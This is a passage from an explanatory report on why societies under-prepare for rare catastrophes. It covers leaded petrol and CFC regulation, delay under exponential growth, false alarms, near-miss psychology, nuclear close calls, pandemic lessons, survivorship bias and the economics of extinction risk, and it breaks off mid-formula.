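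Children with more lead in their blood may also be poorer or live in worse housing, so comparing them with other children can give a misleading estimate of lead's effects. American car racing allowed a better test of the effects on older people, because racing teams could legally keep using leaded fuel after ordinary drivers had to stop. In *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) found that races raised lead in the air, the rate of high blood lead and deaths among the elderly. After the teams switched to unleaded fuel, death rates in counties with races fell well below those in the comparison counties. The researchers estimated the damage at more than $1,100 per gram of lead.

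### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs seemed like a triumph of safety. They don't burn or poison people, and they hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that this stability was the problem. Because nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

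Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom remains unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Scientists had predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but for a decade the evidence of actual loss was weak. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third. Existing models had not predicted this hole in the ozone layer because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter.

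In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They did so before scientists had established that chlorine from CFCs caused the ozone hole. As the evidence grew, they tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use entirely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them comply.

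Restricting CFCs was easier than removing lead for several reasons. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to supervise. DuPont, the largest, had fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. It could hope to sell the replacements, which cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs remained legal. Spray cans already had cheap alternatives. University and government scientists had also studied the problem from the start, so the industry never controlled the evidence as the lead industry had.

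The damage was also partial and reversible. The severe loss occurred over Antarctica in spring, while the layer thinned by only a few percent over most populated regions. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer can recover as the chlorine disappears, but recovery is slow because some CFCs last for about a century. According to the United Nations-backed scientific assessment of 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty.

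Some of this was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its products, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to understand it. The same corrective process, at the same speed, would have come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

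Many of the gases that replaced CFCs trap heat in the atmosphere, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those too.

### The arithmetic of delay

How much a delay matters depends on how fast people take up the technology. Suppose its use doubles every *d* years, and *L* years pass between the first warning and effective control. By the time control arrives, use has grown by a factor of

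2^(L/d)

The exponent L/d is the number of doublings that fit into the delay. With a delay of six years, the results are:

| Time for use to double | Doublings in six years | Growth before control |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 years | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 year | 6 | 64 times |
| Half a year | 12 | 4,096 times |

Leaded petrol spread slowly by this standard. Lead emissions from European roads rose from 31,000 tonnes in 1955 to 119,000 in 1975, doubling about every ten years. A twenty-year delay therefore meant that annual emissions roughly quadrupled. If emissions had doubled every two years, the same delay would have multiplied them by about a thousand.

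Each year of delay also matters more when use grows faster. If use doubles every three years, cutting the delay from six years to five means that use grows about 3.2-fold instead of 4-fold. If use doubles every six months, as it can with software such as AI systems, the same cut means that it grows 1,024-fold instead of 4,096-fold.

The formula assumes that use keeps doubling, but every product eventually runs out of new customers, as hybrid corn did. If one household in a hundred owns a device and no household needs more than one, use can grow at most a hundredfold. If use doubled every half-year, almost every household would own one within about four years. A regulator who needed six years to respond would do so after the whole market had adopted the device.

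Fast growth can also shorten the delay, because more users means more victims, which makes the pattern clearer. This helps much more with poisonings that appear within days than with a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, since adding users does not make the disease appear sooner. Growth can also lengthen the delay, because a larger industry can resist restrictions more strongly.

### Late lessons and false alarms

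The *Late lessons* series documents many such delays. The European Environment Agency published the first volume, which contains 14 case studies, in 2001. For each hazard, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it. The first warnings came in 1896 for radiation, 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. The editors argue that governments hesitate partly because the costs of prevention are immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer and comes later.

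The editors can be criticized for choosing hazards that had turned out to be real, because anyone who studies only those will find that early warnings deserved more attention. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that every case in the first volume was a missed warning. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

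For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for alleged false alarms and found 88. They judged about a third to be real risks and another third to be still uncertain. Most of the rest involved no regulation, or a product that was dangerous in some other way. Only four passed as genuine false alarms:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, which it did not.
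- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that they wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- American regulators were reluctant to let companies irradiate food, which kills germs, because of unfounded fears for consumers' health.

The swine flu programme shows that a false alarm can also come from a reasonable attempt to avoid delay. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distribution would then take too long, because the 1957 flu had spread widely before most people could get a vaccine. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the programme ended, and the vaccine caused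 some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count of false alarms depends heavily on a strict definition. A case counts only if a government regulated the activity and scientists have since become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led British parents to refuse a safe vaccine, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. A case also does not count if frightened customers, rather than a government, drive a harmless product off the market.

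The definition also leaves out excessive rules against real dangers, which is the kind of error that critics of nuclear regulation have in mind.

The figure of four out of 88 also doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because most of the 88 came from a handful of books and articles by people looking for overreactions, just as the first volume came from editors looking for neglect. To find the true rate, researchers would have to list warnings as scientists issued them, before anyone knew which were right, and follow them all for decades.

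## What people and institutions learn from rare events, near misses and survival

When people overfish a lake, the damage returns every season, so those who suffer from it have time and motive to agree on limits. Economists call this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons, because each user gains by taking more from a shared resource and together they ruin it. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) describes a different problem, in which people neglect a danger because it is so rare that they get no practice in dealing with it. He gives three causes of this neglect.

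The first is *unavailability*, the converse of the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember a disaster that has never happened, and no crisis prompts voters to demand action.

The second is *mass numbing*, in which people's concern grows more slowly than the number of victims. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, a disaster that killed a million people would trouble them only about 32 times as much as one that killed a thousand.

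Wiener calls the third *underdeterrence*. Banks may take large risks because they expect a government to rescue them, and a big enough disaster could destroy the institutions that would punish those responsible. The judgment-proof firm is another example.

People may also not see what sets extinction apart from other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst, but only about 23 percent thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

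That answer makes sense for anyone who counts only the immediate deaths, since killing the first 80 percent of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20 percent. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, about half said the step from 80 percent to everyone was the greater one. The share rose to about 77 percent when the researchers added that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. People seemed to care about future generations, but few thought of them without a prompt.

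### Why people overreact to some rare dangers and ignore others

Wiener's argument seems to conflict with the availability cascades over Love Canal and Alar, in which the public worried more than many experts did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a review of the psychology of risk, also notes that people severely overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a talk at an OECD conference, Wiener (2010) reconciled his argument with this pattern by separating unusual dangers that people can picture from extreme ones that they cannot. A plane crash is rare for any one passenger, but people have seen crashes on the news. The public tends to worry more than experts about such dangers. Experts worry more about the most extreme dangers, because no event has drawn anyone else's attention to them. Wiener's examples included a worldwide pandemic, an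 asteroid impact and a global financial collapse.

A series of experiments suggests that people treat a rare event differently when they read about it than when they learn about it for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small sums of money. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real. Four of the six problems offered a choice between a gamble and a certain result.

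| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 points | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 points | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points | 36% | 72% |

The last row resembles a decision about insurance. Most students who read about the large loss paid a small, certain amount to avoid it, while most who relied on experience took the chance. Only 25 students answered each version of each problem, so the percentages are rough. But five of the six differences were statistically significant, and all six went in the direction the researchers had predicted.

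The students who tried the buttons typically pressed them about 15 times in all, or around seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. When the rare outcome was a 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw it.

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that psychologists needed one theory for decisions based on descriptions and another for decisions based on experience. Fox and Hadar (2006) disagreed in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*. They reanalysed the data using the outcomes each student had seen, and most of the choices then fitted the existing theory, in which people give rare events too much weight. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched the outcomes the students had seen, so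 the students had learned correctly from their experience but had too little of it.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. People still chose differently when they learned about a gamble from experience than when they read a description of it, though the size of the difference depended on the kind of gamble. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained even when people's samples matched the true odds. Fox and Hadar's explanation therefore covers most of the effect, but not all.

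Hertwig and colleagues give vaccination as an everyday example. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine and worries, while a doctor who has given the vaccine for years without seeing a seizure is not worried. The parent may give the risk too much weight and the doctor too little.

The dangers in this report are far rarer than the events in these experiments. Someone who lives for eighty years has about a 92 percent chance of never experiencing an event that happens once in a thousand years. Most people who rely only on personal experience will conclude that such an event doesn't happen, which is a reasonable conclusion from what they saw.

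### How quickly the lesson of a flood fades

Floods let economists observe the same behaviour outside the laboratory. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) examines how Americans bought flood insurance before and after 643 large floods. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy. Because the federal government sets the price and does not charge more for a home that has flooded, a rise in sales after a flood suggests that homeowners now think another flood is more likely.

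Gallagher found that after a flood, the share of homeowners with flood insurance rose by as much as 9 percent in the communities it hit. The increase then shrank steadily and was no longer detectable after nine years. The same rise and fall followed a second flood. Less costly floods had as much effect as more costly ones.

Most of these communities had decades of flood records and detailed maps, so one more flood added very little information about the risk. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used fifty years of records, but their behaviour did not match actual insurance sales. Real homeowners gave recent floods much more weight. Some may have forgotten the earlier floods, while others had moved in since. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason, but Gallagher could not see which households had dropped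 their policies.

Flood insurance take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. It was no larger where the two communities had similar flood histories, so people seem to have reacted more to the coverage than to what it implied about the risk to their own homes.

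Gallagher suggests selling insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that people keep the cover they buy just after a flood. Laws passed after a disaster, such as the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, work in much the same way because they stay in force after the public has lost interest.

### What voters reward

Officials will prepare for disasters more readily if voters reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in US counties. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from spending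 on preparedness, such as flood control.

From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over the longer term. These are averages, and the next project would probably save less than those the government had already chosen.

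Voters may reward disaster relief more than preparedness because they prefer payments to themselves over shared benefits, rather than because they are short-sighted. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into two kinds, they found that voters rewarded only payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief for the whole community, such as money for clearing debris, gained no more votes than preparedness did. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe would be an entirely shared benefit.

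Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the view that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government also put prevention first. Support for prevention fell somewhat after people read arguments for relief, but it stayed higher than support for relief. In a test with imaginary state governors, people rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief.

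Both sets of findings can be true. Survey respondents knew what each governor had spent because the researchers told them, whereas real voters see relief on the evening news and may never hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes on prevention measures and found that they passed as often as other ballot measures. Those voters were also informed, since the ballot described each measure. The survey sample was not random, and it is easy to favour prevention in a survey. Still, the evidence suggests that politicians who publicised their preparations might get more credit than they expect. Gilens and colleagues cite earlier research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

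### Near misses that make people bolder

Near misses could give people the experience they lack without anyone dying. The aviation industry learns from them through confidential reports. But people must first recognise that an event was nearly a disaster, and Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations tend to count such events as successes.

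In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA staff and contractors judged the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed. In a later study, people decided whether to take a risk with a Mars rover. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although the calculated risk was the same.

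The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

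A near miss can be a good reason to feel safer. If sprinklers put out a fire, the building's owner learns that the sprinklers work. If rain happens to put it out instead, the owner learns that fires start in the building and that nothing reliable stops them. To draw the right lesson, people have to know what prevented the disaster and whether it would do so again.

### Nuclear close calls

No one has used nuclear weapons in an attack since August 1945, but there have been many near misses. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons through error or misjudgement. The table lists some of the best-known nuclear incidents, including an accident that involved no threat of attack, and what governments did afterwards.

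| Incident | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Messages between the leaders took hours to arrive | Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | An American bomber crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board | The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air |
| American warning centre, November 1979 | Data from an exercise appeared on screens as a real attack | The air force built a separate site for tests |
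| The same centre, June 1980 | A faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles | Engineers replaced the part and added checks for errors |
| Soviet warning centre, September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles | Engineers reworked the software |
| Russian radar, January 1995 | Operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, because Norway's notice had not reached them | Russia and the United States later agreed to open a joint warning centre, but never did |

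Governments learned from these incidents and usually fixed the fault that had caused the latest one, but both countries still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that American military organisations often took such incidents as proof that their safeguards worked, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants approved of the lucky manager.

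The 1979 and 1980 cases give the organisations' view some support, because officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles and called off the alerts. The 1983 case is less reassuring, because much depended on one duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Historians disagree about whether his superiors would have acted on a different report. They also disagree about what happened on a Soviet submarine in 1962, where, by some later accounts, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

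The dispute matters because the yearly risk of war from close calls depends on both how often they happen and how likely each one is to lead to war. Thirteen in 41 years is roughly one every three years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was about 0.3 percent. If the chance was 1 in 10, the risk was about 3 percent. The list may be incomplete, since governments keep such incidents secret. The public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s or about Arkhipov's part until 2002. Secrecy also kept each nuclear power from studying most of the other's mistakes for decades, whereas an airline can read about another airline's mistake within weeks.

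### Pandemics before and after Covid-19

Some countries have learned a great deal from small disease outbreaks, which are much more common than nuclear crises. Taiwan set up a national command centre after the SARS epidemic of 2003. On 31 December 2019, its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms, and Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. In South Korea, an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, killed 38 people in 2015. Too few laboratories had been able to test for it, so the government changed the law to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved a Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. Both countries had other advantages, including tight border controls, so the lessons of earlier outbreaks don't fully explain their success.

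Governments in other countries drew the opposite lesson from a milder event, treating a lucky escape as evidence that they had prepared too much. In 2009 a new strain of influenza spread around the world but killed far fewer people than health officials had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only a small part of them, and critics accused the government of wasting money. The country's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion at the time to little more than a hundred million when Covid-19 arrived. The United States handed out some 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile in 2009 and did not fully replace them.

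Formal plans did not guarantee a good result either. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an assessment by researchers in the United States and Britain, ranked those two countries first and second in the world for preparedness. Both then suffered heavy losses from Covid-19. Britain had learned too narrowly from past pandemics. Its official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans assumed influenza.

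Covid-19 itself was no near miss. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Scientists learned quickly, and companies had vaccines in use within a year of the first reports. Governments have a more mixed record:

- In June 2024, WHO members strengthened the international rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The new rules took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.
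- In May 2025, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement. They left its most disputed part, on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines that result, for later negotiation.
- In August 2025, the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, which many scientists disputed.
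- In January 2026, the United States left the WHO.

This resembles the decline in insurance after a flood, but forgetting can't be the main cause, since almost every adult remembers the pandemic. People disagree about what to learn from it. Some blame governments for acting too late, and others for closing schools and businesses at all. Floods seldom cause that kind of dispute, because nobody thinks flood insurance does more harm than flooding.

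### What a clean record proves

Without a disaster to study, people often point to the years that have passed safely. The number of safe years does put a limit on the risk, but a surprisingly loose one. If the chance of a disaster is *p* every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A common test is to ask how large *p* could be before such a long run of luck became surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

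p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the end of 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war, so the upper limit on the yearly risk is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98 percent. The same record is consistent with a yearly risk of one in a million. It rules out only the most pessimistic estimates, such as a yearly risk of 10 percent. At that risk, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would have been about 1 in 5,000.

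The limit falls slowly. The world would need 300 years without a nuclear war to bring it down to 1 percent a year, and 3,000 years to reach 0.1 percent. People sometimes get a single best estimate from Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of disasters plus one by the number of years plus two. That gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year. But the rule assumes that every possible level of risk was equally likely to begin with, and people can reject that assumption.

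Both calculations also treat 1962 and 1992 as equally dangerous, although the Cuban missile crisis happened in 1962 and the Cold War had just ended by 1992. They also count a year with three false alarms the same as a year with none. A record of close calls is therefore useful, even though people disagree about how close they were.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it, but human extinction would not. Anyone who looks back at history will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk of extinction was large or small. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it.

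Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the effect also hides disasters that are not certain to cause extinction. Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a giant asteroid impact before intelligent life appears. After an impact, intelligent life has only a 10 percent chance of appearing.

| | Planets | Planets where someone is there to look |
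|---|---|---|
| Impact | 500 | 50 |
| No impact | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 |

Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50 have an impact in their past. Scientists who studied all 550 would put the risk at 9 percent, when it was really 50 percent. In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance that observers exist in spite of it, the share of observers who find the disaster in their past is

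PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As *Q* approaches zero, so does this share, however large *P* is. The deadlier a kind of disaster is, the less of it survivors will find in their own history. Ćirković and his co-authors called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow" and thought it could lead scientists to underestimate the risk from asteroids, comets and very large volcanic eruptions. Scientists can partly correct for it with evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon.

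The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias in what people should infer from a clean record. Suppose that scientists on a planet are trying to decide whether the chance of an impact was 50 percent or 10 percent, and they find no trace of one. The probability that they would exist and find a clean record was 50 percent if the chance of an impact was 50 percent, and 90 percent if it was 10 percent. The clean record is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the risk was low. An alien watching from a safe distance would get the same figure, so the scientists' survival does not distort their inference.

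The scientists would get a different answer only if they took their own survival for granted and asked what survivors would see. At the higher risk, 500 of the 550 planets with observers (91 percent) have a clean record. At the lower risk, 900 of 910 (99 percent) do. A clean record is then only about 1.09 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so it is almost useless as evidence. If an impact always prevented intelligent life, every observer would find a clean record in both cases and could learn nothing from it.

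The dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. A well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The opposing argument is that if the universe contains a vast number of planets, some observers will survive somewhere even when the risk is high, so it is not surprising that somebody has survived. Philosophers have not settled which comparison fits humanity's position.

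Survivorship bias may matter little when estimating the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested models of survivorship bias and judged it unlikely to change the result. Other evidence, such as how long related species and other mammals have lasted, also suggests that the risk is low.

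In *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the timing of human existence to estimate how often natural disasters destroy whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. Their result also bears on the particle collider whose safety physicists had debated, because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions in nature for billions of years.

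Neither result covers dangers that people have created. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, but they have had nuclear weapons for only 81 of those years and genetic engineering for about 50. If a technology has existed for ten years and nothing has gone wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 percent on its yearly risk.

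## Why preventing a worldwide catastrophe is underfunded even when the danger is known

Even if governments learned all the right lessons from rare events and near misses, and agreed on how likely a worldwide catastrophe was, someone would still have to pay to make it less likely. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh asks why so few people have a reason to pay.

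Leigh argues that protection from a worldwide catastrophe is worth far more to humanity as a whole than to anyone who might pay for it. Its benefits cross borders, and many go to people who are not yet born. Inventors also earn more from new capabilities than from defences against them.

### Benefits that cross borders

A lower risk of extinction is a *global public good*, meaning it benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it. Suppose a $10 billion disease-monitoring programme would be worth $100 billion to the world, and one country would receive $4 billion of that benefit.

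| Who pays | Cost to the country | Benefit to the country | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The country alone | $10 billion | $4 billion | −$6 billion |
| Other countries | $0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 25 such countries, equally | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |

The country declines to pay for the programme alone, although the world would gain $90 billion overall if it did. If all 25 countries reason this way, the programme doesn't get funded. All 25 would be better off sharing the cost, but each would do slightly better still if the other 24 paid for all of it.

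A larger country with 25 percent of the benefit would gain $25 billion, so it could sensibly pay the whole bill, and the others would be protected for free. But it would turn down a second $10 billion programme worth $30 billion to the world, because its own share of the benefit would be only $7.5 billion. On this reasoning, the world will get too little protection rather than none, and large countries will probably supply most of it.

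### People who are not yet born

Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but Leigh points out that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them. Suppose the monitoring programme were worth another $900 billion to people born over the next thousand years. The country's voters would still gain only $4 billion, and their willingness to spend more than that would depend on how much they cared about their descendants.

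How much this gap matters depends on a dispute in ethics. On the "total view", extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a "person-affecting view", an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh leans towards the total view, but someone who rejects it can still accept the other two gaps. Leigh also cites calculations in which protecting the lives of people already alive is enough to justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI.

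### Capability and defence

Leigh treats the risk of extinction as a function of two things:

risk = f(A, D)

Here A is dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a deadly virus, and D is defence, such as vaccines and disease monitoring. Risk rises with A and falls with D. If M is the effort that goes into reducing the risk, a little more effort changes the risk by

(∂f/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂f/∂D × ∂D/∂M)

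The left-hand bracket is the effect of holding back dangerous capability, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The right-hand bracket is the effect of building up defence. Both are negative, so either kind of effort makes the world safer.

Companies and states have much stronger reasons to develop powerful technologies than to develop defences against them. A company can sell a more capable AI model, and a state with a new weapon gains an advantage over its rivals, but much of the benefit of a defence goes to competitors and later generations. Leigh concludes that the problem is the mix of innovation rather than innovation itself.

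He does not specify the function f, but a simple version shows how the wrong mix can raise the risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and is proportional to A/D. If dangerous capability (A) doubles every three years and defence (D) every six, then after twelve years A has grown 16-fold and D only 4-fold, so the yearly risk is 0.4 percent. If both had grown at the same rate, it would still be 0.1 percent.

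The same research often helps both defenders and attackers. Better modelling, for example, helps scientists design vaccines and pathogens. Leigh describes how researchers ordered fragments of DNA and assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in roughly six months. A government that wants more defence therefore has to judge which projects will help defenders more than attackers, rather than just fund more biology.

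Leigh adds that there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate the risk, and that governments struggle to get credit for preventing disasters. The lecture gives good reasons to expect too little spending, but it does not measure how much governments spend or how large the shortfall is.

### Paying to avoid a threshold

Countries could close the funding gap with a treaty under which each pays its share. Whether they keep to it may depend on how well they understand the danger. Some dangers have a threshold, such as a level of warming beyond which the climate changes abruptly.

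Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recreated this situation as a game for 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them that it was about the climate. The students played in groups of ten. Each started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group, with the first ten chips at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15.

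Before buying chips, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how many chips they would each buy. With a threshold of 150 chips, the fair share was 15 each, which cost €6. Everyone ended up with €32.50 if they all bought their fair share, and with €16 if nobody bought any chips.

The game had four versions. Where a figure was uncertain, a computerised wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips, and every value in the range was equally likely.

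| Threshold | Loss for each student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold sharply reduced it. When students did not know the threshold, 16 of the 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to miss it, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of missing it. Yet these students had proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold. On average, they proposed a group total of about 167 chips and pledged about 16 each, but then bought only about eight each. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.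 The two groups that missed it failed because one student in each bought far fewer.

### Why an uncertain threshold invites free-riding

The difference comes from what a single chip is worth to the student who buys it. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and the other nine students have bought 135 chips. A student who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 return and triggers a €15 loss, so cheating leaves the student worse off.

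Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the group is about to buy 200, which would be completely safe. A student who leaves out one expensive chip again saves €0.95 after the lost return. This raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs the student €0.15 on average, so the student gains by leaving out that chip and the next one too. Every student has the same incentive, so together they cut back to 100 chips or fewer, where the loss is certain.

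In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand. Let w be the width of the range, X the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the return on it to the buyer. Students have a reason to keep buying their full share only if

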